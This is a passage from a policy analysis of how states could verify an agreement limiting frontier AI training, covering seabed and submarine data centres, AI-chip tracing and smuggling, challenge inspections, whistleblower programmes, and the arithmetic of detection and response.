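Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect a vessel 35 metres underwater, but they can detect the ships that install it. Teague and colleagues therefore think the best time to find a seabed site is during construction. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Most ships broadcast their identity and position. If one switches off its transmitter, radar satellites can still find it. Investigators already use these satellites to find ships that evade sanctions or fish illegally.

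They also want analysts to watch the yards that can build pressure vessels, and they assume there are 20 to 30 such yards. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. The French submarine builder Naval Group made Natick's vessel.

Cable ships are probably a better place to look than vessel makers. A submarine's hull must survive at hundreds of metres, but at 35 metres the water adds only about 3.5 atmospheres of pressure, and many makers of industrial tanks could probably build a vessel for that. Designs filled with fluid at the same pressure as the sea need even less strength. Teague and colleagues expect that factories could one day produce the vessels in series, which would weaken checks on their makers.

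Installation is conspicuous too. Highlander's contractor towed the Shanghai data cabin 220 km and lowered it from a crane ship at a tenth of a metre per minute. Installing a hundred vessels would take a hundred such operations, or at least many trips. Analysts could still miss them if the owner finished the work before the agreement began, or if it looked like ordinary offshore construction. Ships would keep visiting after installation if the site needed repairs.

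Another place to look is the shore. A 150 MW underwater data centre needs a substation on land where its cable starts, unless a wind farm or another power source at sea supplies it. That substation is as visible as any other, and somebody would have to explain where the power goes.

Teague and colleagues judge that evading a treaty would be much harder on the seabed than in an underground site or a disguised industrial building, because repairs are difficult and marine construction is hard to hide. The disguised building would be easiest, since its equipment arrives in ordinary lorries and nobody notices its staff. This ranking is an engineering judgement, as no state is known to have tried any of these at frontier scale. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle to find underwater sites, but think that informants and records of who holds each chip could still expose them.

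### The law in coastal waters

A sensor with a range of 5 to 20 km would usually have to be in the host's waters. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, a belt up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) wide, including the seabed and airspace. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which excludes spying and surveying, and foreign submarines must travel on the surface. A rival therefore can't lawfully lay microphones or send sonar drones there without the host's permission. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts these rules.

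If a site were 10 km from shore, like Highlander's at Shanghai, a foreign ship just outside the territorial sea would be 12 km away. In good conditions, the ship might hear a 150 MW cluster, but not a 15 MW one, which can be heard from only 1 to 4 km away.

Between 12 and 200 nautical miles from shore, the coastal state controls the building of installations and must give notice of them, but foreign ships may sail freely. The United States holds that its navy may also gather intelligence there, including by listening, and China disputes this. Such listening is plainly forbidden closer to shore, in the territorial sea.

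A treaty's usual protection for national technical means would not change this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, protected only methods consistent with international law. A host that found a foreign microphone in its harbour could remove it, complain about the intrusion, and draw attention away from what it had recorded.

The parties could instead agree to accept each other's sensors. Teague and colleagues suggest networks of seabed microphones or regular surveys by underwater drones, and argue that a state that refused them would attract suspicion. The suspicion would often be unfair, because a state might refuse to keep its submarines' movements secret. Microphones that can pick up the sound of a transformer can also pick up submarines leaving port. The United States had a similar secret to protect when it refused seabed inspections in the Seabed Treaty talks.

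A narrower arrangement might be easier to accept. If another party pointed to something specific, such as an unexplained visit by a cable ship, the host could allow a drone survey of a particular stretch of seabed and send its own vessel along.

### Servers aboard a submarine

A nuclear submarine has its own power and plenty of cold water, and rivals find it very hard to track. There are few published estimates of how much computing one could hold. Scher and Thiergart say that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, with those on aircraft carriers producing the most. They cite this as a reason to think a state could generate power covertly.

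Suppose a submarine could supply 30 MW to its computers, which is probably a generous assumption. Most nuclear submarines send the reactor's steam mainly to turbines that turn the propeller, and their generators are much smaller. A slow-moving submarine needs little power for propulsion, because the power required rises roughly with the cube of speed, but its owner would have to install larger generators to turn the spare steam into electricity.

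| Power for computing | Chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 20,000 H100s | 145 days |
| 30 MW, with chips like those at Colossus 2 | 35,000 H100-equivalents | 82 days |
| 3 MW, roughly what existing generators might spare | 2,000 H100s | 4 years |

A large missile submarine could hold 20,000 H100 chips. Their servers would weigh about 320 tonnes, less than six Trident missiles, and such a submarine carries around 20 missiles. The same computing power would fit in about 110 of Nvidia's newer 72-chip cabinets. Making room for the equipment would probably mean removing missiles.

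Cooling would also be manageable. Removing 30 MW takes about 0.7 cubic metres of sea water a second if the water warms by 10°C, and a submarine's reactor already gives off several times as much heat. But the pumps make noise, and a missile submarine survives by being quiet and slow. Running the reactor near full power for months would also use up fuel meant to last decades of lighter use.

Repairs would be easier on a submarine than in a sealed vessel on the seabed, because the crew could reach the servers. At Meta's failure rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have about 2,300 failures regardless of how many chips shared the work, or about 16 a day if the run took 145 days. The submarine would have to fit technicians and spare parts alongside its ordinary crew. Missile submarines also normally return to port after two or three months, before a 145-day run would finish.

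The lack of a data cable would hinder training itself relatively little. The text for a large run might take up 60 terabytes, which the crew could bring aboard on a few dozen drives, and they could carry the finished model ashore the same way. But a submerged boat can receive very little data by radio and can't easily reply, so researchers on land could neither watch the run nor correct it. The submarine could not share a training run with other sites or serve the model to users. All the experiments before a final run would have to take place elsewhere.

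The cost is harder to justify. At $31,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost about $620 million, while a new American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion. Converting an existing submarine would be cheaper but slow. In the 2000s the United States refuelled four ballistic missile submarines and converted them to carry cruise missiles, which took each out of service for roughly three years. Britain and France each have four ballistic missile submarines, about the minimum for keeping one at sea at all times, so either country would lose much of its nuclear deterrent if it gave one up.

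### Detection, attack and the case for a ban

A data centre on the seabed, unlike one aboard a submarine, would be vulnerable once a rival had found it, because it could neither move nor work without its cable. Sabotage at sea is also hard to trace. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic in 2022. Denmark, Germany and Sweden told the UN Security Council that the explosions were deliberate, but did not establish publicly who was responsible. Researchers have used underwater loudspeakers to disrupt hard drives, though this would not work on solid-state drives, which have no moving parts.

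In the earlier arithmetic, a known seabed site has a high s, because an attack would probably succeed, and perhaps a low C, because nobody works there and the attacker might escape blame. Supporters of MAIM therefore have less reason to worry about the seabed than about bunkers, though they would still be concerned about finding the site.

Attacking a submarine on patrol, by contrast, would not be worthwhile. If a rival had a one-in-twenty chance of finding and sinking it, p × s × L would be 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5, against a cost of at least 15. The true cost would be far higher, because sinking a nuclear power's submarine is an act of war. The rival also would not know which submarine carried the servers, so searching for the data centre would look like hunting for the other side's nuclear deterrent.

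Detection would depend on what the submarine did in port. Satellites can count boats at known bases and see a long stay in a shipyard, but they can't tell a conversion for computing from an ordinary refit. Inspectors on board would be able to tell, but warships are immune from foreign inspection unless their owner agrees, and no navy would readily let a rival look inside a missile submarine.

A ban on training aboard submarines would thus be hard to verify, and it would address an unlikely case. A state with 20,000 chips could house them in several ordinary buildings on land for far less money and run its experiments there, without giving up a submarine. A state might put computers on a submarine to keep a military model working through a war, but that needs far fewer chips and would probably fall below a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents. The best argument for including submarines is that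 states would give up almost nothing today by accepting the clause, and it would keep AI projects separate from nuclear forces.

China would bear nearly all the cost of the seabed clause, because Highlander could not expand at Shanghai and would have to close its Hainan site if its vessels exceeded the size limit. A duty to declare underwater data centres would be cheaper for China and give rivals most of the same information. The parties could also require every such site to have a platform above the water, as the one off Shanghai already does, so that satellites could find it and inspectors could land there.

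## Tracing AI chips to limit what a hidden site could hold

A state could hide a data centre in a warehouse, in a mine or on the seabed, but it would need thousands of AI chips wherever it built. Other states could therefore track the chips instead of searching for the building. If they knew where every advanced chip had gone since it left the factory, no hidden site could have any. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if no new chip could escape such a system, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

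### The few firms that make the chips

AI chips are easier to trace than most goods because few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost all advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

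A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate that market. The last specialised step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC dominates that too. After packaging, the chips pass to a wider range of companies. Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and others build them into servers, which they and their distributors sell around the world. According to Epoch AI, most smuggled chips seem to leave the legal trade at this stage, through server makers or small Asian cloud companies.

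The packaging plant is therefore the best place to start counting chips. Taiwan's status complicates this, because China does not accept that Taiwan can sign treaties as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### From the factory to the register

To track AI chips, inspectors would have to compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a missile plant, but a worker could carry chips out in a bag. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a packaging plant received 5 million stacks in a year and shipped 900,000 H100s, its operator would have to account for the remaining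 500,000 stacks as stock, spares or scrap. Inspectors would also have to see the rejects destroyed, because a dishonest operator could report good chips as scrap. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would stop production at any plant whose output inspectors could not track.

Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a technical body would have to approve the move. Inspectors could watch the chips leave and arrive, and seal the crates as the IAEA does with nuclear material. The IAEA has more than 23,000 such seals in place. Transit needs care because one lorry can carry about 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft in transit to become more useful to a cheat as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

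Each state would then keep a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and its owner could not sell the parts. Without that rule, the owner of a million chips could report 3% of them as failed each year and secretly keep those 30,000 chips.

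Inspectors would not have to look at every chip to check a register. Suppose a state lists 2 million chips at declared facilities, but 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, are somewhere else. If inspectors pick 600 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

During a random check, inspectors would have to stop all movement of chips, or the owner could bring missing ones back in time. Random checks also can't detect a chip that was never registered, so inspectors would need sales records from chip and server makers. Scher and colleagues suggest sampling these records too, since companies would object to sharing all of them.

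### Location checks built into chips

A chip could also help to prove where it is. Inspectors would place a trusted device at a declared facility, and the device would send each chip a random number. The chip would sign the number with a secret key stored inside it and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal went there and back within a tenth of a millisecond, the chip could be no more than 10 km away. A chip in a mine 200 km away would need at least 2 milliseconds, and its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up.

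A state could defeat a location check by extracting a chip's key, installing it in another device at the declared facility and moving the chip. Scher and colleagues think that current chips would probably not withstand a state's attempts to extract the key. They also say that current chips lack the necessary firmware and that owners could refuse to install it. They cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a state that fears being caught would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or retrofit old ones. Baker and colleagues add that states may not trust the chips' suppliers, and that insecure chips may need replacing. Location checks would therefore do little to help an agreement that began soon.

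### How many chips are unaccounted for

No government runs a complete register today. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, which it compiles from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures for chips sold up to the end of 2025:

| Owner | AI chips (millions) |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI can name | 15.7 |
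| China, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but Epoch AI measures its total in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. They think more work could trace much of the 4.5 million in the second and third rows, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. They take that million as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

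A million hidden H100s would be enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each. To rule out even one such site, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 10,000 chips in 20.2 million, or about 0.05%.

Epoch AI's estimates of companies' chip holdings were not meant to be accurate enough to reveal a hidden site. Epoch AI did not follow individual chips, but estimated, for instance, that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and assigned chips to Microsoft roughly in proportion. It has much better data on CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes its power capacity and has disclosed how many chips it runs. Even so, its 90% range for CoreWeave at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. The difference of 55,000 is enough to equip five sites with 10,000 each.

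Errors elsewhere can be much larger. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents to its estimate of the world total, as many as the supposed limit on hidden chips.

Chip makers also record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may be months before the chips run in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating. The other 4 million were presumably in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, and inspectors who counted only working data centres would miss them.

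An owner's name also doesn't reveal where a chip is, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the data do not show which country chips are in. A government could order a company with a well-documented stock to hand over 10,000 chips, and the estimate would not change. The limit of a million therefore assumes that every named owner is honest. It is also a worldwide figure, so it does little to help a government worried about one rival. For Washington, the 1.12 million chips in the China row matter more than the 3.36 million below it, and Epoch AI does not break the China row down by company.

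The gap has probably grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the same share remained untraced, the limit on what a hidden site could hold would rise to 2.5 million.

States could quickly reduce the uncertainty about how many chips are unaccounted for once an agreement gave them access to better records. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these companies could report serial numbers from their own inventories. States could also compare customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.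 At about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 H100s.

### Chips sold before the agreement

Tracking chips at the factory would miss any that a state hid before signing, and those chips would matter from the first day. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to cover most chips almost at once, because most are in a few large data centres, but they allow two years to find the smallest clusters. They suggest that governments buy chips from small owners, including broken chips that somebody might repair.

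A hidden stock of chips would wear out within several years, since its owner could not replace them. But better algorithms could make up for the losses. If a third of the chips failed each year while algorithms became six times as efficient, the remaining chips could do four times as much useful work as the year before (6 × ⅔ = 4). A hidden stock would become less dangerous with age only if the agreement also slowed research on algorithms.

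### Smuggling

Smuggling despite American export controls shows how hard it is to track chips when the receiving country does not cooperate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, and equal to two-thirds of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten do not attribute to any owner.

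Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations described as diverted or missing, allowed for false allegations, and assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade. This gave about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the figure than it seems. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with a similarly wide range.

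Individual cases show where a register would help. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers (Fortune, 2026). The indictment says the company buying the servers lacked room to store or use them all, which an inspection at the delivery address would have revealed. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has established publicly whether the other 50,000 went to China. In a much smaller case, Florida prosecutors said two men had set up a fake property company to send 400 older chips through Thailand and Malaysia.

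Smuggling already supplies enough chips for a secret project. The Supermicro case alone involved around 80,000 chips of various types, several times the estimated 12,000 behind five recent Chinese models. An agreement could make smuggling harder. Selling smuggled chips is currently legal inside China, so Chinese police have no reason to stop it, but under a treaty Beijing would have to register the chips. If the Chinese government itself were cheating, however, it could leave the smugglers alone and buy from them.

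### Chips made in China

China's own chip industry could supply a hidden site without any smuggling. Its main constraint at present is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, though Huawei's chips will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

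If Nvidia makes 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly what the growth rate above implies, 1% of its output is 200,000, enough for 20 sites with 10,000 each. Chinese production therefore already matters for an agreement that halts frontier training, even though it is far too small for China to win a race.

China would have to let inspectors into its chip and memory plants, as TSMC and the Korean memory makers would. If it refused, the draft would require those plants to stop production, which other states could hardly enforce. Scher and colleagues propose tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines than on exports of chips, since a state could otherwise join the agreement, build factories and then withdraw. Older equipment already in China would weaken controls on new machines.

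### Gaming cards and secret factories

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer chips, which can also train models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's performance on the measure that American export rules use. By that measure, about 30,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s. They would draw about 13.5 MW, against 7 MW for the H100s, and exchange data much more slowly, so a frontier run on gaming cards is unattractive today.

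A smaller run is more practical. With 3,000 gaming cards, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, would take a month at the efficiency assumed for H100s, or four months if slow connections cut efficiency to a quarter. Gaming cards would therefore be an immediate problem for a strict agreement. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, work that now needs 10²⁶ operations would come within reach of the same cards in about two and a half years, or sooner if developers found better ways to train over slow connections. The parties could register large sales of such cards, but not every card that individuals own.

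Secret chip factories are the most distant of these problems. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. As the compute needed for a violation falls, a cruder and smaller factory might be enough. It would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so other states would probably lose the ability to find small data centres before they lost the ability to find chip factories.

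### What tracing adds to a siting ban

Without chip tracing, states could enforce a ban on data centres in bunkers, mines and submarines only by finding the forbidden sites. A government that searched a rival's mountains and found nothing could not be sure that nothing was there. If the rival's chip accounts balanced to within 2,000 H100-equivalents, the government would know that a secret site could hold no more than that, and that a training run of 10²⁶ operations there would take about four years. The limit would be the same if the chips were in a warehouse or a vessel on the seabed.

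Tracing would also make accusations easier, because a government could ask another to account for missing chips without exposing its spies or satellites. For example, it could hand over a list of 8,000 serial numbers from a manufacturer's sales records and ask to see the chips.

But tracing cannot stop a state from moving declared chips underground or fortifying the building that holds them. A state with 50,000 registered chips in an ordinary building could move them into a tunnel 500 metres away after giving 14 days' notice, with inspectors checking the chips at both ends. The register would list the new address, the chip counts would still match, and the chips would still pass a location check accurate to 10 km. If the owner instead poured five metres of concrete over the existing building, even the address would stay the same.

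In either case the owner has broken no rule, but a rival that relied on being able to destroy the chips has lost most of that ability. The drafters could have the register record depth and overhead cover and let the technical body refuse moves to protected places, but that would amount to a siting ban.

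## Inspections, informants and the response to a violation

Satellites and chip records may leave a government with a list of suspicious buildings and a few thousand chips that nobody can locate. To learn more, it has to get somebody inside the buildings or hear from somebody who works there.

### Visits at short notice

The usual model for a challenge inspection is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that no member has ever used this power. Nobody therefore knows how well it would work against an uncooperative state.

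Scher and colleagues adapt this idea in MIRI's draft treaty. A state with credible information about a violation asks the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection. If the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 visits a year.

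The searches at the gate matter because servers can be moved quickly. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, and 50 pairs of workers, each pair removing a server every 20 minutes, would empty the hall in just over eight hours. Transformers and chillers would take far longer to remove. Inspectors who found an empty hall with 15 MW of cooling would have good reason to keep looking, but the host could say that it had cancelled a project. Officials can search lorries only if they reach the site in time, which may be difficult at a remote mine. A submarine on patrol could not meet the 24-hour deadline.

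The council is a bigger weakness. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Under that rule, neither member of a two-country council could block a visit alone. Neither is likely to accept up to 20 visits a year on those terms, given that Moscow offered only three in 1963.

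Inspectors also need to look for hidden rooms at declared sites, using the design checks that Baker and colleagues borrow from the IAEA. The best time to look is before the walls are closed, because a hidden cluster may be hard to notice afterwards. An extra 15 MW would add 10% to the power use of a 150 MW site, which a careful audit should reveal. At a site the size of New Carlisle (1,037 MW), it would add about 1.5%, which could pass as measurement error. A state might therefore find it easier to hide 10,000 chips inside a very large declared data centre than in a mine.

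### What a visit gives away

An underground command post is hard to destroy partly because an attacker doesn't know its depth, the position of its air shafts or the thickness of its doors. Inspectors looking for chillers and power cables would learn much of this. In the earlier arithmetic, a strike on a bunker had a cost of 15 and a 0.2 chance of success, which made it worth 6. If a visit raised that chance to 0.6, the strike would be worth 18, more than its cost.

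A visit that found no AI chips would also make the rival less afraid of a secret project, so it would have less reason to attack over AI. But if an ordinary war broke out, the rival could still use what it had learned from the visit, so an honest state would have weakened its defences to prove its honesty.

Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. The tradeoff also affects data centres with no military role. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

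Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving its rivals unsure whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He wants inspection methods that reveal only whether the state is complying, and that let it check what inspectors recorded and kept. He accepts that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government, and that some leakage is unavoidable.

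Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors see but must still help them answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and give access to a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. These rules suit a search for chemicals, but in a search for AI chips, the covered equipment may be the chips themselves.

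Inspectors could still learn a lot without lifting the covers. A cabinet of recent AI chips draws so much more power than an ordinary one that they could recognise it by its thicker cable. They could also work out the maximum power that the site's transformers, generators and cooling plant could support. If the limit were 3 MW, the site could not run 10,000 H100s, which need 15 MW. Inspectors would have to check this capacity as well as the power in use, because the host could switch the chips off for the day.

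A random choice of rooms is less reassuring. If a site has 100 rooms and the chips are in two of them, inspectors who may open 20 rooms have a 36% chance of finding the chips, and those who may open 50 have a 75% chance. They would have no chance if those two rooms were missing from the site plan.

Managed access therefore works best for showing that a site has no large cluster. It can't rule out a small one, because a command post may draw a few megawatts without one. It also can't establish what any chips are used for. If inspectors found 1,500 AI chips in a bunker, the host could say that they processed radar data, and the only proof might be logs that no military would hand over.

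### People who know

Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying as three ways to learn from people. They treat inspections as a supplement, because a state with good security can disguise a site, but any site needs people who know about it. A secret data centre involves builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants as well as researchers. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors and probably leaves out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

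Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92% with 500 people, and 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22% with 50.

If a state picked 50 especially loyal people, each with a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one of them would talk would be about 5%. A state could also give most workers a cover story, such as telling electricians that they were wiring an ordinary server hall. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer researchers.

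A whistleblower programme is meant to make each person more likely to talk. Scher and colleagues would oblige states to protect informants and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and treat confidentiality contracts that conflict with a report as void. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need another source of money, because a state caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Rewards also encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that somebody else had confirmed.

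Informants also need a safe way to report, because a government running a secret project may watch their phones, computers and homes. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspecting side controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. Staff could also check what their employer had declared about their own work, and might notice a false statement even if they did not know about the violation it hid. This would work well for declared companies but would do little to expose a secret project, whose staff would not be on any list. Some of them, however, might have come from a declared laboratory or still work for a supplier.

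Inspectors could interview researchers and ask why a well-known engineer had stopped publishing or changed employer. Skilled liars might deceive the inspectors, and lie detectors would not help much. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their own staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

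National intelligence agencies can spy without the host country's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. States could also run sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project or offer to rent chips to one. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own checks and receive everything the treaty's technical body collected. Smaller countries would have to trust one of the two. Baker and colleagues think this might be acceptable, because each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

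### Checking limits on research

Some agreements would restrict research as well as training, to stop better algorithms from reducing the number of chips that a violation needs. Such limits are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. MIRI's draft lets anybody keep 16 H100s undeclared, so no search for data centres would detect the work.

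The catalogue's 28 mechanisms include eight for covert projects, with whistleblowers and intelligence at the top of the list. Another 12 apply to declared organisations. For example, software could scan a company's code for forbidden experiments and report only suspicious findings, and inspectors could work full-time inside the company, as American nuclear regulators have at power plants since 1978. Five more mechanisms concern the use of declared chips, and the other three aim to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

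Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could track where many of them work. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

A state that found a better method on a few secret chips would still need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. It could avoid this check only by using a large secret cluster. The catalogue therefore names undeclared data centres as the hardest problem in verifying research limits, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves.

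### How much a clean search proves

Suppose that before any search there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret project. If it does, satellites would miss it 80% of the time, chip accounts 50% and human sources 50%. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. The chance that a project exists after they find nothing is then

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

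Out of 100 such countries, ten would have a project and the search would miss two of them. The 90 honest countries would also pass, so two of the 92 with clean results would be cheating.

The three methods may not fail independently. A state might run its project inside a military service that has guarded sites, its own supply of Chinese-made chips and loyal staff, and so defeat all three methods at once. If 40% of secret projects were hidden this well, the methods together would miss 41% of projects, even if they did well enough against the other 60% to keep the same average success rates as before.

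| How the methods fail | Chance that all miss a project | Chance of a project after a clean search, if it was 10% before | The same, if it was 40% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 2.2% | 12% |
| A good deception defeats all three in 40% of cases | 41% | 4.4% | 21% |
| Chip accounts and human sources always fail together, and satellites catch nothing extra | 50% | 5.3% | 25% |
| A deception defeats nearly everything | 90% | 9.1% | 38% |

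Repeating the search helps much only in the first case. If the methods fail independently each time, a second clean search lowers the 2.2% to 0.4%. With the 40% deception, it lowers the 4.4% only to about 4.3%, because any remaining project is probably one that these methods cannot find.

Harack and colleagues recommend combining imperfect tools so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The table suggests choosing tools that a single deception would not defeat all at once. If the cooling plant is under a roof, a fourth kind of satellite adds little, but an accountant at a chip supplier may still have useful information.

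Even accurate investigations can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a country has 200 suspect sites and that each investigation has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a site holds secret chips. An honest country would have a 98% chance of at least one false accusation, and would face four on average. If there is a 10% chance that the country has a secret project and an 80% chance that investigators would find it, the average number of true alarms is 0.08, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. A second check that was also wrong 2% of the time, independently of the first, would clear nearly all the false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

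### Judging the evidence in time

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and Daley argues that technical facts limit the answer but do not settle it. During the test ban talks, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was true, but how practical it was depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite every possible hiding place as proof that it could not be verified. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides should test evasion methods in advance and publish its conclusions and their uncertainties, but not the details a cheat would need.

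Who carries out inspections affects whether other states believe the findings. Baker and colleagues think states may trust a neutral body more than a rival's officials, but such a body takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. One compromise is a national office that hires citizens of third countries.

Under MIRI's draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Even if the council then ordered an inspection immediately, inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. A state that asked for an inspection at once could skip the wait for an explanation, but the council has no deadline for deciding. At Fordow, inspectors arrived about five weeks after Iran's letter, even though Iran had reported the plant itself. The next table shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need, at the rate used above for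 hidden sites.

| Training run | Time |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the draft's limit) | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 290 days |

The smallest run would finish before the accused had to explain anything. The owner could then copy the finished model onto a pocket-sized drive, so destroying the data centre would not destroy the model. Daley says a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

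Rivals have more time than the table implies, because the state must first gather chips, install power and cooling, and usually run experiments. Even the first Colossus, which SpaceXAI built quickly and in the open, took 122 days to build. A finished model is also of limited use without chips to run it, and inspectors might notice if the state used its declared chips. Late detection could therefore still help, but an agreement with a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would depend on catching a project during construction.

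### When detection is not enough

The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, why a state should fear being caught if nobody would respond. In North Korea, for example, the IAEA found signs of undeclared plutonium and demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

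Some invented numbers show why better sensors cannot make up for a weak response. Suppose that a state gains 40 from a successful secret project and loses 100 if others catch it and punish it. If they catch 80% of projects but punish only one in five of those, the chance of punishment is 16%, and cheating is worth

0.84 × 40 − 0.16 × 100 ≈ 18.

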